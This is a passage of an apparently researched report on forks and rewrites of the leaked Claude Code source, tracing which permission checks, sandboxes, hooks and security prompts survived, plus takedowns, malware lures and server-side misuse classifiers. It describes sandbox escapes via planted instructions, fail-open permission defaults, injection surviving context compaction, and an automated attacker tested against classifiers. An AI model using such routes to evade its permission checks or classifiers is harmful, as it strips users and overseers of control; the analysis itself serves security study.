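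OpenClaude is designed to run Claude Code's tools with any company's model. Its developers report changing six files and adding 786 lines, about 0.15% of the leaked code, in an early README saved by the GitHub user LUC1AS in *OpenClaude*. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenClaude* (2026) shows that another early copy was last changed on the evening of 1 April, so the fork was working with other models, by its developers' account, within two days of the leak.

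The new code translates Claude Code's requests into the format other providers expect and passes the system prompts along, so any security text in those prompts should have reached the new model. The new code does not include the safeguards that run on Anthropic's servers. The injection probe, for example, can only examine traffic that goes to Anthropic.

Better evidence about OpenClaude comes from OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) describes a critical flaw that would have let an agent controlled by planted instructions escape the sandbox. *CVE-2026-35570* describes another, which under certain settings let commands reach files outside the permitted folders. The developers fixed both in version 0.5.1.

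These records show that OpenClaude contained a sandbox and permission checks, and that both had serious flaws. They do not show whether the flaws came from the leaked code or from OpenClaude's changes. If they were in the leaked code, free-code probably has them too. The original free-code repository shows no changes after 1 April, so nobody has fixed them there.

OpenClaude's developers have continued to maintain these safeguards. Socket's *@gitlawb/openclaude* reproduces the README for version 0.15.0, from May, which describes yes-or-no prompts before the agent runs sensitive commands. According to the copy in CodeKK's *openclaude*, by December the program had permission modes such as `acceptEdits` and an option to skip permissions altogether, like the official program's.

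Two of OpenClaude's later defaults affect safety in less obvious ways. It no longer reads the `.claude` folders where Claude Code keeps its settings, so a user who switches from Claude Code loses any rule written there, such as one blocking all `aws` commands, unless they copy it across. New installations also send requests to the project's own gateway, which selects the model by default. The user then doesn't decide which company's trained safeguards apply, and may not know which company's do.

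### Other forks compared

Removing telemetry and adding model providers seem to be more common aims than removing security prompts. In the README for another fork, *Better-Clawd*, x1xhlol promises "no telemetry" and a choice of Anthropic, OpenAI or OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The README covers speed and branding at some length but not security prompts, permissions or the sandbox. It also mentions reducing the program's dependence on outside services, which could affect any safeguard that needs Anthropic's servers.

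The fork claude-private has a narrower aim. SourcePulse's *claude-private*, a short summary of the project, describes it as a replacement for version 2.1.88 that removes more than 17 telemetry mechanisms and leaves the main connection to Claude untouched. The summary doesn't cover the fork's permission checks, but they are probably intact. The fork turns off automatic updates, so its users miss Anthropic's fixes unless they rebuild it. The developer included a tool for removing telemetry from newer official releases, which suggests that this change never required the leaked source.

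Plain mirrors, at the other extreme, change nothing. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Van Clief, 2026), an index from 1 April, describes one as containing the extracted source with "no additions, rewrites, or analysis". A mirror keeps all the scaffold's safeguards, at least as text. Many people read these copies but never ran them.

The table covers only the scaffold. "Probably kept" means that the developer's list of changes doesn't mention the safeguard and that other details suggest it is still there.

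| | Plain mirror | free-code | OpenClaude | Better-Clawd | claude-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security prompts | Kept | Removed, according to its README | Passed on in early versions, unknown since | Unknown | Unknown |
| Permission checks and approval prompts | Kept | Probably kept | Kept, with a flaw until version 0.5.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sandbox | Kept | Probably kept | Kept, with a flaw until version 0.5.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
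| Reports to Anthropic | Kept | Removed, according to its README | Unknown, though the project includes a privacy check | Removed, according to its README | Removed, according to SourcePulse |
| Models it can use | Claude | Claude and OpenAI's models | Most providers' models and local ones | Claude, OpenAI's models and others through OpenRouter | Claude, and others through a separate program |

### An unrepresentative sample

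*Inside Claude Code* reported more than 40,000 forks of the leaked code, so four altered forks are a tiny sample. Nobody appears to have published a survey of what the forks' owners changed. Most forks are probably unchanged, because a GitHub fork starts as an exact copy.

The sample also over-represents forks whose developers advertise what they removed. A search for "guardrails removed" will find free-code, but it will miss a fork whose owner tightened the checks or quietly changed the default permission mode, as well as private copies inside companies or criminal groups. Van Clief's index instead favoured repositories for people who wanted to study the code. It listed four with the original source and one with a rewrite in Python. None of its descriptions mentioned removing a safeguard, although free-code had already been out for a day.

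Fork maintainers used READMEs partly to attract developers who disliked telemetry or wanted a choice of models, and had less reason to describe a sandbox they had not changed. The many "unknown" entries in the table are therefore weak evidence of whether forks usually keep their permission checks. Finding out would require comparing the code in a random sample of forks, which Anthropic's takedown notices have made harder to collect.

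## Reimplementations and the safeguards they left out or rebuilt

A fork of Claude Code keeps every safeguard in the scaffold unless somebody deletes it, while a reimplementation has only the safeguards somebody builds. The permission checks in free-code, a fork, probably survived because its author left them alone. If the author of a reimplementation never gets to permission checks, the new program has none.

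Developers also notice a missing tool much sooner than a missing safeguard. If a rewrite has no tool for editing files, the agent fails at its first task and somebody adds the tool. An agent with no check on shell commands still works, and it finishes sooner because it never stops to ask for approval. The missing check matters only when the model proposes a destructive command, such as `rm -rf ~/photos-2019`, which would delete a folder of photos.

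One safety advantage of rewriting is that the new code doesn't inherit the old code's bugs, although it has its own. Every fork of Claude Code inherits any flaw in how the original parses shell commands.

The best-documented rewrite is claw-code (also written Claw Code). Its developers kept dated lists of what it lacked compared with the original, and later of its faults, so readers can follow individual safeguards from week to week.

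### A rewrite with the original at hand

The first version of Claw Code, written in Python, was committed at 15:16 UTC on 31 March, just under seven hours after Chaofan Shou announced the leak. An early README described it as a "clean-room Python rewrite" that copied no proprietary source. The developers directed the work through oh-my-codex, a layer on top of Codex, so an AI agent wrote much of the code.

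In a strict clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the code builds from the description. Claw-code's README describes a single session that began with reading the structure of the original. The developers then moved to Rust and checked the Rust version against a copy of Claude Code's TypeScript source on one developer's disk. They could therefore see which safeguards Claude Code had, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for any that are missing from claw-code.

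### Full access, listed as a fix

That comparison is in *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026), a file from 04:01 UTC on 1 April, less than 13 hours after the Python commit. It includes four "critical items requested by the user":

- The agent should have its tools in prompt mode, where a user gives one request on the command line and the program works on it without a conversation.
- The default permission mode should be `danger-full-access`.
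- A bug that put stray characters in front of tool inputs should go.
- The agent's loop should have no limit on the number of turns.

The file marks the default mode as "fixed", with changes to the program's start-up code and to the settings file it creates for new projects. The word "fixed" suggests that claw-code used to start in a different mode. "The user" is probably the developer in charge, since the file reads like a coding agent's report to the person who gave it the job. So the permissive default was probably chosen by a person who asked for full access.

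Together, the four items describe an agent that takes one request and works until it finishes the task. Nobody is available to answer questions during the run, so an approval prompt would only stop the work.

Anthropic had faced the same problem. A week before the leak, it described Claude Code's defaults as "purposefully conservative" and conceded that they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic responded by having auto mode's classifier handle the approvals, whereas claw-code's developers removed them without adding a replacement.

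Other gaps in the same file look like plain omissions. The most serious concerned hooks, the user's own scripts for vetting tool calls. claw-code read the user's hook settings, displayed them in its reports and mentioned them in the system prompt, but *PARITY Gap Analysis* found no code that ran the hooks. If a company had a hook to stop the agent from uploading files with customer data, an employee who moved to claw-code and entered the same hook would have seen it listed, but the upload would still have gone through. This is worse than a visibly missing safeguard because people rely on the hooks they see listed.

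The Rust version also lacked the tool that lets the model ask the user a question, the tools for entering and leaving a planning phase, and the commands for auto mode. Claude Code keeps separate validation and security code for each tool, while claw-code had nearly everything in one file with less specific behavior. The list of next steps did put hooks ahead of more tools, partly because hooks affect permissions.

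The file contains nothing about Claude Code's policy on misuse. The comparison went module by module, covering parts such as tools, hooks and plugins, so it could easily miss a few sentences in a prompt that have no module of their own.

### Checks arrive before the default changes

Two days later, claw-code had far more protective code. Claw Code's *Parity Status* (2026), from 3 April, counted 292 commits by three authors and about 48,600 lines of Rust. Several of the additions were safeguards:

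- File tools now had size limits and checked that a path really lay inside the project, even if a symbolic link disguised where it led.
- A permission layer of 340 lines could refuse file writes outside the project and refuse shell commands that change anything while the agent was in read-only mode.
- The program tested whether the machine could actually isolate a process before it reported that a sandbox was available. Previously it had only checked that the necessary tool was installed.

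The state of the checks on shell commands is less clear. A commit from that afternoon ticked off all nine planned parts, including warnings about destructive commands. *Parity Status*, which seems to be slightly later, calls the same work "merged on main" in one place and "branch-only" in another. According to its more detailed passage, the dedicated module had not reached the main version, and claw-code had one module for shell commands where Claude Code has 18. That passage is more believable than a tick in a list, so users who built claw-code that day probably didn't have these checks.

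The developers also wrote ten automated test scenarios for claw-code, three of which covered permissions. In these, the program had to refuse a forbidden file write, run a shell command after the user approved it, and not run one after the user declined. The tests are good evidence that the permission checks worked when they were on. But they used a stand-in for Anthropic's server that returned scripted replies, so they don't show how a real model behaves in claw-code.

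The developers had built and tested a permission system in three days, but most of the safeguards did nothing by default. The README that Claw Code (2026) published with the code on 3 April still gave `danger-full-access` as the default, which left the permission system off, and described hooks as "Config only".

### Five routes to full access

Two weeks later, the project's roadmap contained the sharpest criticism of this default. The entries are more persuasive than an outsider's complaint because they come from people working on the program and include commands that anyone could repeat.

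According to Claw Code's *ROADMAP #87* (17 April 2026), a tool runs without asking the user if the current permission mode is at least as high as the level the tool requires. Both shell tools require full access, which was also the default for new users, so every shell command passed the check. The entry describes this as an inversion of least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the rights it needs. `claw doctor`, the command that checks whether an installation is in order, did not mention permissions.

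Together with related entries, the roadmap describes five ways for a user to end up with full access without clearly choosing it:

1. The user sets nothing, and the program falls back to full access.
2. The user chooses a restrictive mode, but a typing error makes the settings file unreadable. The program drops the file without a warning, falls back to full access and reports that the configuration is fine.
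3. The user sets the mode through an environment variable and misspells it, with the same result.
4. The user runs the setup command, `claw init`, which writes full access into the new project's settings.
5. The user picks a setting named `dontAsk`, expecting fewer interruptions, and gets full access.

The second and third are examples of failing open, where a safeguard that breaks lets everything through. If a company started twenty agents from one shared settings file with a missing bracket, all twenty would run with full rights, and the status report would look the same as if someone had granted those rights on purpose.

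The fourth had the widest reach, since a setup command is the first thing a careful new user runs. In an entry of 18 April, Claw Code (2026) noted that the command's output contained none of the words "danger", "permission" or "access". Its only instruction was to "review and tailor the generated guidance". The setting was also saved in a file inside the project folder, so a developer who shared the project with that file would have passed full access on to colleagues who used claw-code. By contrast, according to Anthropic, the current version of Claude Code ignores `auto` as a starting mode if the setting comes from a project's own settings files.

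*ROADMAP #87* calls a permissive default "defensible" when a person is using the program interactively, and objects to it mainly for agents that run in batches. That seems too generous, since asking for permission is easiest when the person who can answer is already at the keyboard. The risk that Zhu and colleagues measured for auto-approve in other scaffolds is another reason against a permissive default.

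The amount of work required can't explain why Claw Code kept full access as its default. The entry on the setup command estimated that a safe starting value would take about five lines of code. Claw Code's *Commit Graph* (2026) counted 1,341 commits by 21 April, roughly a thousand more than on 3 April, and the default still hadn't changed.

Two changes from that last day suggest where the developers' attention was. They gave the setup command structured output for scripts, one of the improvements the entry had asked for. The new fields show which files the command created or skipped. The developers did not add the fields the entry had also requested for the resulting permission mode and security warnings.

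The other change fixed a test that expected full access but failed because a leftover settings file had lowered the permission mode to `workspace-write`. The developers fixed it by running the test in a clean folder, which is sound practice. But at least one automated test now depended on the permissive default and would fail if anyone made that default safer.

### A safer default by June

By early June, Claw Code's default had changed to `workspace-write`, according to its README, and was described in the user guide as "the safe default". According to the documentation, the agent can read files in this mode and edit them inside the project. Shell commands, web access and sub-agents need explicit escalation. The user must now request full access through a command-line option, an environment variable or a settings file.

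The change came between 21 April and early June, so the permissive default lasted at least three weeks and at most about nine and a half.

With the June default, the proposed command to delete `~/photos-2019` would no longer run without the user's approval, because it is a shell command. This default is looser than Claude Code's Manual mode on file edits and stricter than its `acceptEdits` mode on shell commands.

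That strictness gives users a reason to turn full access back on if they have to approve every directory listing. An earlier roadmap entry was a complaint that claw-code required full access even for shell commands that didn't need it.

Old projects may not have benefited from the new default. claw-code uses the built-in default only if it finds no other setting, and the April setup command wrote `dontAsk` into each project's settings file. Unless a later version changed what `dontAsk` means or rewrote those files, these projects still run with full access after an update.

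| | Claude Code, March | claw-code, early April | claw-code, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permission mode | Asks before file writes and shell commands | Full access | Edits files in the project, needs escalation for shell commands and the web |
| Hooks | Run, and can block an action | Loaded, never run | Listed as a feature |
| Checks on shell commands | 18 modules | One module, with more on a separate branch | Unknown |
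| Limits on file paths | Asks about files outside the project | Added by 3 April | File edits limited to the project |
| Sandbox | Optional, off by default | Present, with better detection from 3 April | Present, default unknown |
| Classifier in place of the user | Auto mode, as a research preview | None found | Not among the listed modes |
| Policy on misuse | In the system prompt | Not in the parity files | Unknown |

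The original's default also changed in August, to auto mode on most plans. Anthropic reported that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This evidence deserves some caution because it came from sessions that Anthropic's own safety systems had flagged and one of its models had graded. Still, it is a reason to judge a default by whether anything besides the user examines the action, rather than by how often it prompts the user. In April's claw-code, the permission gate approved every tool.

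Hooks got a similar repair. If one hook in the settings is malformed, the June version skips it and keeps the valid ones. A malformed hook that was meant to block something therefore still fails open, but `claw doctor` now reports it.

claw-code's history doesn't fit the simple idea that rewrites lose safeguards because nobody gets round to building them. That happened with hooks. The largest loss, though, came from a deliberate choice that outlasted the code needed to reverse it. The history also reverses what the projects' own advertising would suggest. free-code promised "all guardrails removed" and probably still asked before deleting a folder. claw-code made no such promise, and for at least three weeks it would have deleted the folder without asking.

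One project can't show how common either pattern is. claw-code is also unusually well documented, and developers who publish their program's faults may be more likely than others to fix them.

### Copies of the rewrite

A fix reaches only the people who update. Someone who copied claw-code on 3 April got the permission layer and the file checks, but also the full-access default. They have the June default only if they merged the later changes or made the same change themselves.

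At least one other project, hackcode, includes claw-code's parity file of 3 April. This is evidence that the two projects are connected and perhaps share code. Neither the file nor the name hackcode establishes what the project is for or how its permissions work.

A project's name is generally a poor guide to which code it derives from. According to claw-code's README, the package called `claw-code` in Rust's public registry is a deprecated stub that installs only a message pointing to a program called `agent-code`. A count of projects with "claw" in the name would include software without claw-code's safeguards and miss copies that have them.

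### Borrowed names for permissions

Safeguards can also spread when one team imitates another's design without copying its code. Barbaste and colleagues compared the same scaffolds at two points within one quarter of 2026 and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to move hooks between scaffolds, including hooks that block dangerous actions.

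It is harder to tell whether permission designs spread the same way, because different teams can arrive at the same idea independently. Gemini CLI's YOLO mode resembles Claude Code's `bypassPermissions`, but an option to approve everything is simple enough to think of without copying. An unusual name that appears in two tools is better evidence of copying than a common feature they share.

claw-code's permission modes are `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`. Codex has three sandbox modes with exactly these names, as course slides from UT Austin show. It is hard to believe that two teams hit on "danger-full-access" separately, and claw-code's developers were working through Codex at the time. They may have borrowed the names on purpose, or the coding agent may have supplied them.

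claw-code took the names of its modes from Codex but not the design behind them. Codex has a sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can touch, and a separate approval policy, which determines when it must ask. A user can therefore let Codex work without questions and still confine it to one folder. claw-code merged the two settings into a single scale, so in April a user who wanted no questions also had to give up that confinement. In Codex the operating system enforces the sandbox mode, while in claw-code the mode of the same name is mainly a check inside the program, separate from its sandbox. The slides recommend `workspace-write` with approval on request, which is also what a fresh installation of Codex uses, and warn that `danger-full-access` is "never your default".

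Claw-code took the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option and several mode names from Claude Code, and translated the mode names into its own three permission levels. In a settings file, `acceptEdits` became `workspace-write` and `plan` became `read-only`, both reasonable matches. Claw Code's *ROADMAP #91* (2026) showed that the program accepted `plan` in a settings file but rejected it on the command line.

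Claw-code borrowed the name `dontAsk` from Claude Code but gave it nearly the opposite meaning. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, this mode is meant for locked-down scripts and allows only tools that the user has approved in advance. It denies anything else without asking. In April's claw-code, the mode allowed everything without asking. An administrator who copied `dontAsk` from a restricted Claude Code set-up into claw-code's settings would have given the agent unrestricted use of every tool.

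## How fast the copies spread and what harm has been recorded

Withdrawing version 2.1.88 from npm could not remove the copies people had already made. The modified fork free-code, for example, was on GitHub more than twelve hours before Anthropic released a replacement version.

### The first days in UTC

Published accounts of the leak mix time zones, so computer records are a better guide to the order of events. The release times in the table come from the registry data in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026*. VentureBeat reported that Chaofan Shou posted at 4:23 a.m. US Eastern, which is 08:23 UTC. At least one later timeline mislabels the Eastern time as 04:23 UTC.

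It is harder to tell when claw-code was first published. The developer Sigrid Jin, writing as instructkr (2026) in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, described waking at 4 a.m. on 31 March to news of the leak and publishing a Python version before sunrise. That cannot be Korean time, because 4 a.m. in Seoul was 19:00 UTC on 30 March, before Anthropic had published the package. It could be US Pacific time, where 4 a.m. was 11:00 UTC, but the first Python commit is stamped 15:16 UTC, or 8:16 a.m. Pacific, which was after sunrise. The commit's timestamp is better evidence than Jin's account, although a developer's own computer sets it.

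| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 22:36 | Anthropic publishes version 2.1.88 | npm registry |
| 31 March, 08:23 | Shou announces the leak on X | News report, converted from Eastern time |
| 31 March, within hours of the post | First mirrors appear on GitHub | News reports, no exact time |
| 31 March, 11:11 | free-code appears | GitHub's creation time |
| 31 March, 15:16 | claw-code's first Python version | Commit time |
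| 31 March, 23:32 | Anthropic publishes version 2.1.89 | npm registry |
| Late 31 March, US time | GitHub receives Anthropic's takedown notice | News report, no exact time |
| By 1 April | GitHub disables about 8,100 repositories | News reports |
| By 2 April | Anthropic is working with GitHub to undo the excess takedowns | Statement by Boris Cherny |
| By 5 April | npm no longer delivers the file for version 2.1.88 | Direct check of the registry |

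The technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 1 April that Anthropic had withdrawn the npm package, but the exact time of the withdrawal is unclear. According to the security company Zscaler (2026), people had also downloaded the code from Anthropic's own cloud storage, so withdrawing the package would not have been enough to stop the copying.

### What the star and fork counts measure

On GitHub, a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of a repository under another account. Each takes a click or two, and people can star a program without reading it or fork it without downloading it. Someone who downloads the code without a GitHub account adds to neither count. After the leak, people also had a reason to fork code they never meant to run, because they expected Anthropic to have it taken down.

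By 23 April, free-code had 8,038 stars and 1,858 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Only 101 accounts had asked for notifications about the repository. None of these numbers measures how many people ran free-code.

The counts for the leaked code itself are more confusing. *Inside Claude Code* reported more than 40,000 forks, and a blog post, *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, gave 41,500. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) then reported a repository with over 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks. According to Van Clief, those last two figures were for the main mirror before the takedowns.

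The figures probably belong to claw-code. They can't belong to the mirror Anthropic named in its notice, because GitHub counted only about 8,100 repositories in that mirror's whole network. The Hacker News also described the repository as still accessible, which fits claw-code better than the mirror, which GitHub had disabled. If so, many of the reported "forks of the leaked code" are copies of claw-code. Its early README states that the snapshot was "no longer part of the tracked repository state", which implies that the repository at first contained the leaked source. Copies made early enough may therefore contain Anthropic's source, while later ones contain only the rewrite. Nobody appears to have counted how many of each exist.

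The published figures for claw-code conflict mostly because they come from different dates:

| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | More than 50,000 | Not given | The project's README |
| 1 April | 105,000 | Not given | Van Clief |
| 19 May | 191,900 | 109,900 | Star History |
| June | More than 193,000 | More than 109,000 | ghtrends |

According to the README, claw-code also passed 50,000 stars within two hours of publication. A copy of instructkr's README on another code server has that claim next to an entry stamped 23:10 UTC on 31 March, almost eight hours after the first Python commit. The copy therefore supports the star count but not the claim that it took only two hours.

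Interest faded quickly. By 19 May, claw-code was gaining 89 stars a week, according to Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026). In the README, the developers later called claw-code closer to a public exhibit than a product and sent people with real work to two other projects, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). The repository may therefore have few regular users despite its 193,000 stars.

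People can also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024) describes a repository that posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. In a field experiment, Shen, Sood and Weitzel bought stars for randomly chosen repositories of new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads or forks. There seems to be no evidence that anyone bought stars for claw-code or free-code, and the news coverage is enough to explain their popularity.

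### One notice, 8,100 repositories

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright holders ask platforms to remove infringing copies. The notice named a mirror posted by the user nirholas and nearly 100 forks of it, according to Briefly's summary of news coverage, *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, but GitHub disabled far more repositories than that.

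GitHub treats a repository and its forks as one network. If a network has more than 100 repositories and the copyright holder alleges that most of the forks infringe as much as the parent, GitHub can apply a takedown notice to all of them. PiunikaWeb reported that Anthropic had made this allegation and had described the entire repository as infringing. GitHub (2025) had recorded the same procedure a year earlier for another Anthropic notice, which it processed against a network of 438 repositories.

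GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* also describes a milder option, giving a user about one business day to make the changes a copyright holder requests. This would have been little use for a mirror, since removing the leaked code would leave nothing in the repository.

The 2026 takedown was large by GitHub's standards. In all of 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The Claude Code network had 8,100 repositories, equal to about 17% of the 2025 total. Some accounts, including Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, mistakenly describe the takedown as thousands of notices.

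Many of the people affected had never copied the leak. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository that contains examples, documentation and skills (instruction files for particular agent tasks), but not the program's source code. Developers who had forked it also received takedown notices, including Theo Browne, who had only edited a skill. This most likely happened because the mirror belonged to the same fork network as Anthropic's public repository, so GitHub's rule applied to both.

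Cherny wrote that this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that the company cut the request to one repository and 96 forks. Those 97 addresses are about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Some of the other 8,000 or so may also have contained leaked code, because Anthropic may not have listed every copy. The published figures therefore don't show how many copies the takedown removed, or how many repositories without leaked code it disabled.

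### Where the code survived

In early April, Zscaler still found the leaked code in hundreds of public repositories. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reported further copies on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices. Many independent computers can hold the same files on such a platform, so no single company can delete them all.

One copy of the leaked source may have survived in Anthropic's own repository. A reader commenting on Van Clief's article wrote that somebody had submitted it there as a pull request (a proposed change). Anthropic closed the request without accepting it, but the reader said the code could still be viewed through the repository and at least three similar requests were open. This is one person's comment, but it is plausible because GitHub keeps the contents of rejected pull requests. The reader also warned that nobody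 could be sure such copies were authentic or unaltered.

The reimplementations had better legal protection. Van Clief quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who thought that rewriting the TypeScript code in Python "probably means copyright doesn't apply". This is an opinion rather than a court ruling, and it is less convincing if the developer had the original open while rewriting it. Van Clief also questions whether copyright covers the original, because Cherny had stated that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to the program, and US law does not automatically give copyright to AI-generated work.

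Modified forks have no such defence, since they contain Anthropic's text, but some of them lasted too. OpenClaude was still in development in December. free-code was still listed on GitHub on 23 April, although its developer wrote that the repository was "blocked" while the parent project changed owners. The catalogue entry does not attribute the block to a takedown. By that date, others had made 1,858 forks of free-code and republished it elsewhere, including as an npm package, so its survival no longer depended on the original page.

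Later research confirms that the source could still be obtained. HarnessSecurity-Bench and Barbaste and colleagues' study both relied on circulated copies. Researchers with no special access could therefore get the code and publish detailed work on it, and an attacker could have obtained and studied it too. The studies do not prove that a particular mirror was still online at publication, because either team might have saved its copy early.

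### Fake downloads that carried malware

The best-documented harm came from fake copies of the leaked program. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that criminals already using AI products as bait added fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories to their campaign within 24 hours of the leak.

Zscaler analysed one of these repositories. Its README contained an accurate account of the source map, followed by a claim that the developer had rebuilt the code into a working fork with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. The promise of no message limits should have been a warning sign, because providers enforce usage limits on their servers, so changing the scaffold cannot lift them.

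An attack on a curious developer ran like this:

1. The developer searched Google for "leaked Claude Code" and found the repository near the top of the results.
2. The developer downloaded an archive from the repository's releases section, where GitHub projects offer finished programs.
3. The archive contained `ClaudeCode_x64.exe`. When the developer ran it, it installed two other programs.
4. One of them, Vidar, stole information from the computer. The other, GhostSocks, let criminals route their own internet traffic through it.

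Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported on 3 April that the link was no longer in the search results. Zscaler had also found the same repository under a second account, where the download button didn't work.

A later security article, *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, gives the only figures for the lure's reach. The repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and people had downloaded the latest version of the malicious file at least 533 times. The article also names a third malicious program, PureLog Stealer.

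The 533 downloads don't show how many victims there were, because security researchers also download such files and some people never open what they download. The figure also leaves out earlier versions of the file, so the total number of downloads was probably higher. The forks matter less than they seem to, because a GitHub fork copies a repository's code but not the files in its releases section.

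The criminals needed only news of the leak and a believable file name, not the contents of Claude Code's source. In March, before the leak, the security firm Huntress found a similar campaign that used fake installers for OpenClaw, another AI agent, to deliver the same two programs. The leak gave criminals new bait, but the campaign would probably have reached other victims without it.

Two other incidents often appear in accounts of the leak's harm and belong in a different category:

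- Attackers put a remote-access trojan into axios, a widely used JavaScript library with no connection to the news outlet of that name. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March may have received it. This was a separate attack on the library. It began after Anthropic published the faulty package, but it ended almost five hours before Shou's post.
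- A user called pacifier136 registered five npm packages with the names of Claude Code's internal components. A developer who tried to build the leaked source might have installed them by mistake, and the researcher Clément Dumas warned that the owner could later add malicious code. The packages were empty. The Hacker News later updated its story to report that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself, to keep attackers from using them.

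### Damage to people who ran unsafe copies

No public report appears to describe a person who lost files, money or credentials because a genuine fork or rewrite of Claude Code lacked a safeguard. Such losses were possible, since claw-code defaulted to full access in April and OpenClaude's sandbox had a flaw. But a vulnerability record describes what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone was harmed.

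Security firms predicted this kind of harm soon after the leak. Zscaler warned that attackers could now more easily exploit two known flaws that let a hostile project's settings run commands or steal the user's API key (the credential that gives access to a paid model). Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, warned that someone who can read the code Claude Code uses to shorten long conversations could plant instructions that survive the shortening and keep influencing the agent for the rest of the session. Neither company named a victim, but both warnings apply to users of the official program as well as to people running copies.

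Zscaler also wrote that attackers were "already" spreading altered versions with backdoors, but the case it documented was the fake download, a malicious program that used Claude Code's name. It did not describe a working fork with a hidden backdoor, which would be more dangerous because its user would have no reason to suspect anything.

The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. Official versions of coding agents also sometimes delete the wrong files, so someone who loses a folder may blame the model. A person using an unauthorised copy of a company's program has little reason to complain to the company. free-code also removed the logging that would help its users find out what had happened.

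### Crimes committed with a fork or a rewrite

As of early December 2026, no public threat report appears to identify a crime committed using a modified fork or a reimplementation of Claude Code. The reports from Zscaler and Trend Micro describe criminals who used the leak as bait, but nothing in them suggests that the criminals used the leaked scaffold to write their malware or run their campaign.

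How much this lack of reports tells us depends on how often investigators would recognise such a crime. Suppose criminals used forks in 50 attacks, and each attack had a 1% chance of leading to a public report that named the fork. The chance of no reports would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each attack had a 10% chance of leading to such a report, the chance of no reports would be about 0.5%. These rates are invented for illustration, but there are good reasons to think the true rate is low.

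Investigators usually start from what an attacker leaves behind, such as a malicious file, a stolen password or a connection to a suspicious server. Malware written with free-code may look the same as malware written with the official program or by hand. Investigators would normally need the attacker's computer or the model provider's records to identify the scaffold. If the attacker ran OpenClaude with a model on their own machine, no provider would have records. Fake downloads are far easier to document, because the file and its web address are the evidence, and security companies routinely look for both.

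Such crimes may also have been rare, since criminals could already get an agent without approval prompts, and switching models might reduce refusals more than using a fork. The lack of reports is consistent with both rare and undetected misuse. Providers would have to publish how much of the abuse they detect comes from modified copies of their scaffolds to show which is more likely.

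## What the provider can still enforce from its servers

A modified copy of Claude Code that uses Claude must still send each request to a server that runs the model's weights. Before returning an answer, that server can check which account is paying, whether the account may use the requested model, and whether the conversation looks like misuse. The copy's author can't remove these checks because they run on the server.

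### Classifiers and the fallback to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with extra classifiers on the server. According to Anthropic, these classifiers react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

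The cybersecurity check has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the server blocks it. A copied scaffold can change the text it sends but cannot access the activations or the second model.

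What happens after a block depends on how the user connects:

- In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Opus model answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model it was. At the time of release this was Opus 4.8.
- On the API, the server refuses the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users can't change it.

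A fork that connects through the API would therefore normally get a refusal. The fork's author can program it to try Opus 4.8 next, but that doesn't produce Fable 5's answer.

The difference between the two models can be large. In a test of writing exploits for known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of attempts (221 of 250), and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no such score for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fired so consistently on its cyber tests that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

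### How well the classifiers worked in tests

One of those tests was ExploitBench, in which a model builds exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so an agent could do some work before the block.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to carry out a short hacking task, and could go back and try again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5.

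This result doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because Fable 5 also has different weights and Anthropic gave no result with its classifiers off. The 5% also describes only one product on the service, and Opus 4.8 remained available. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, but the classifiers matter more for harder work that only the strongest model can do.

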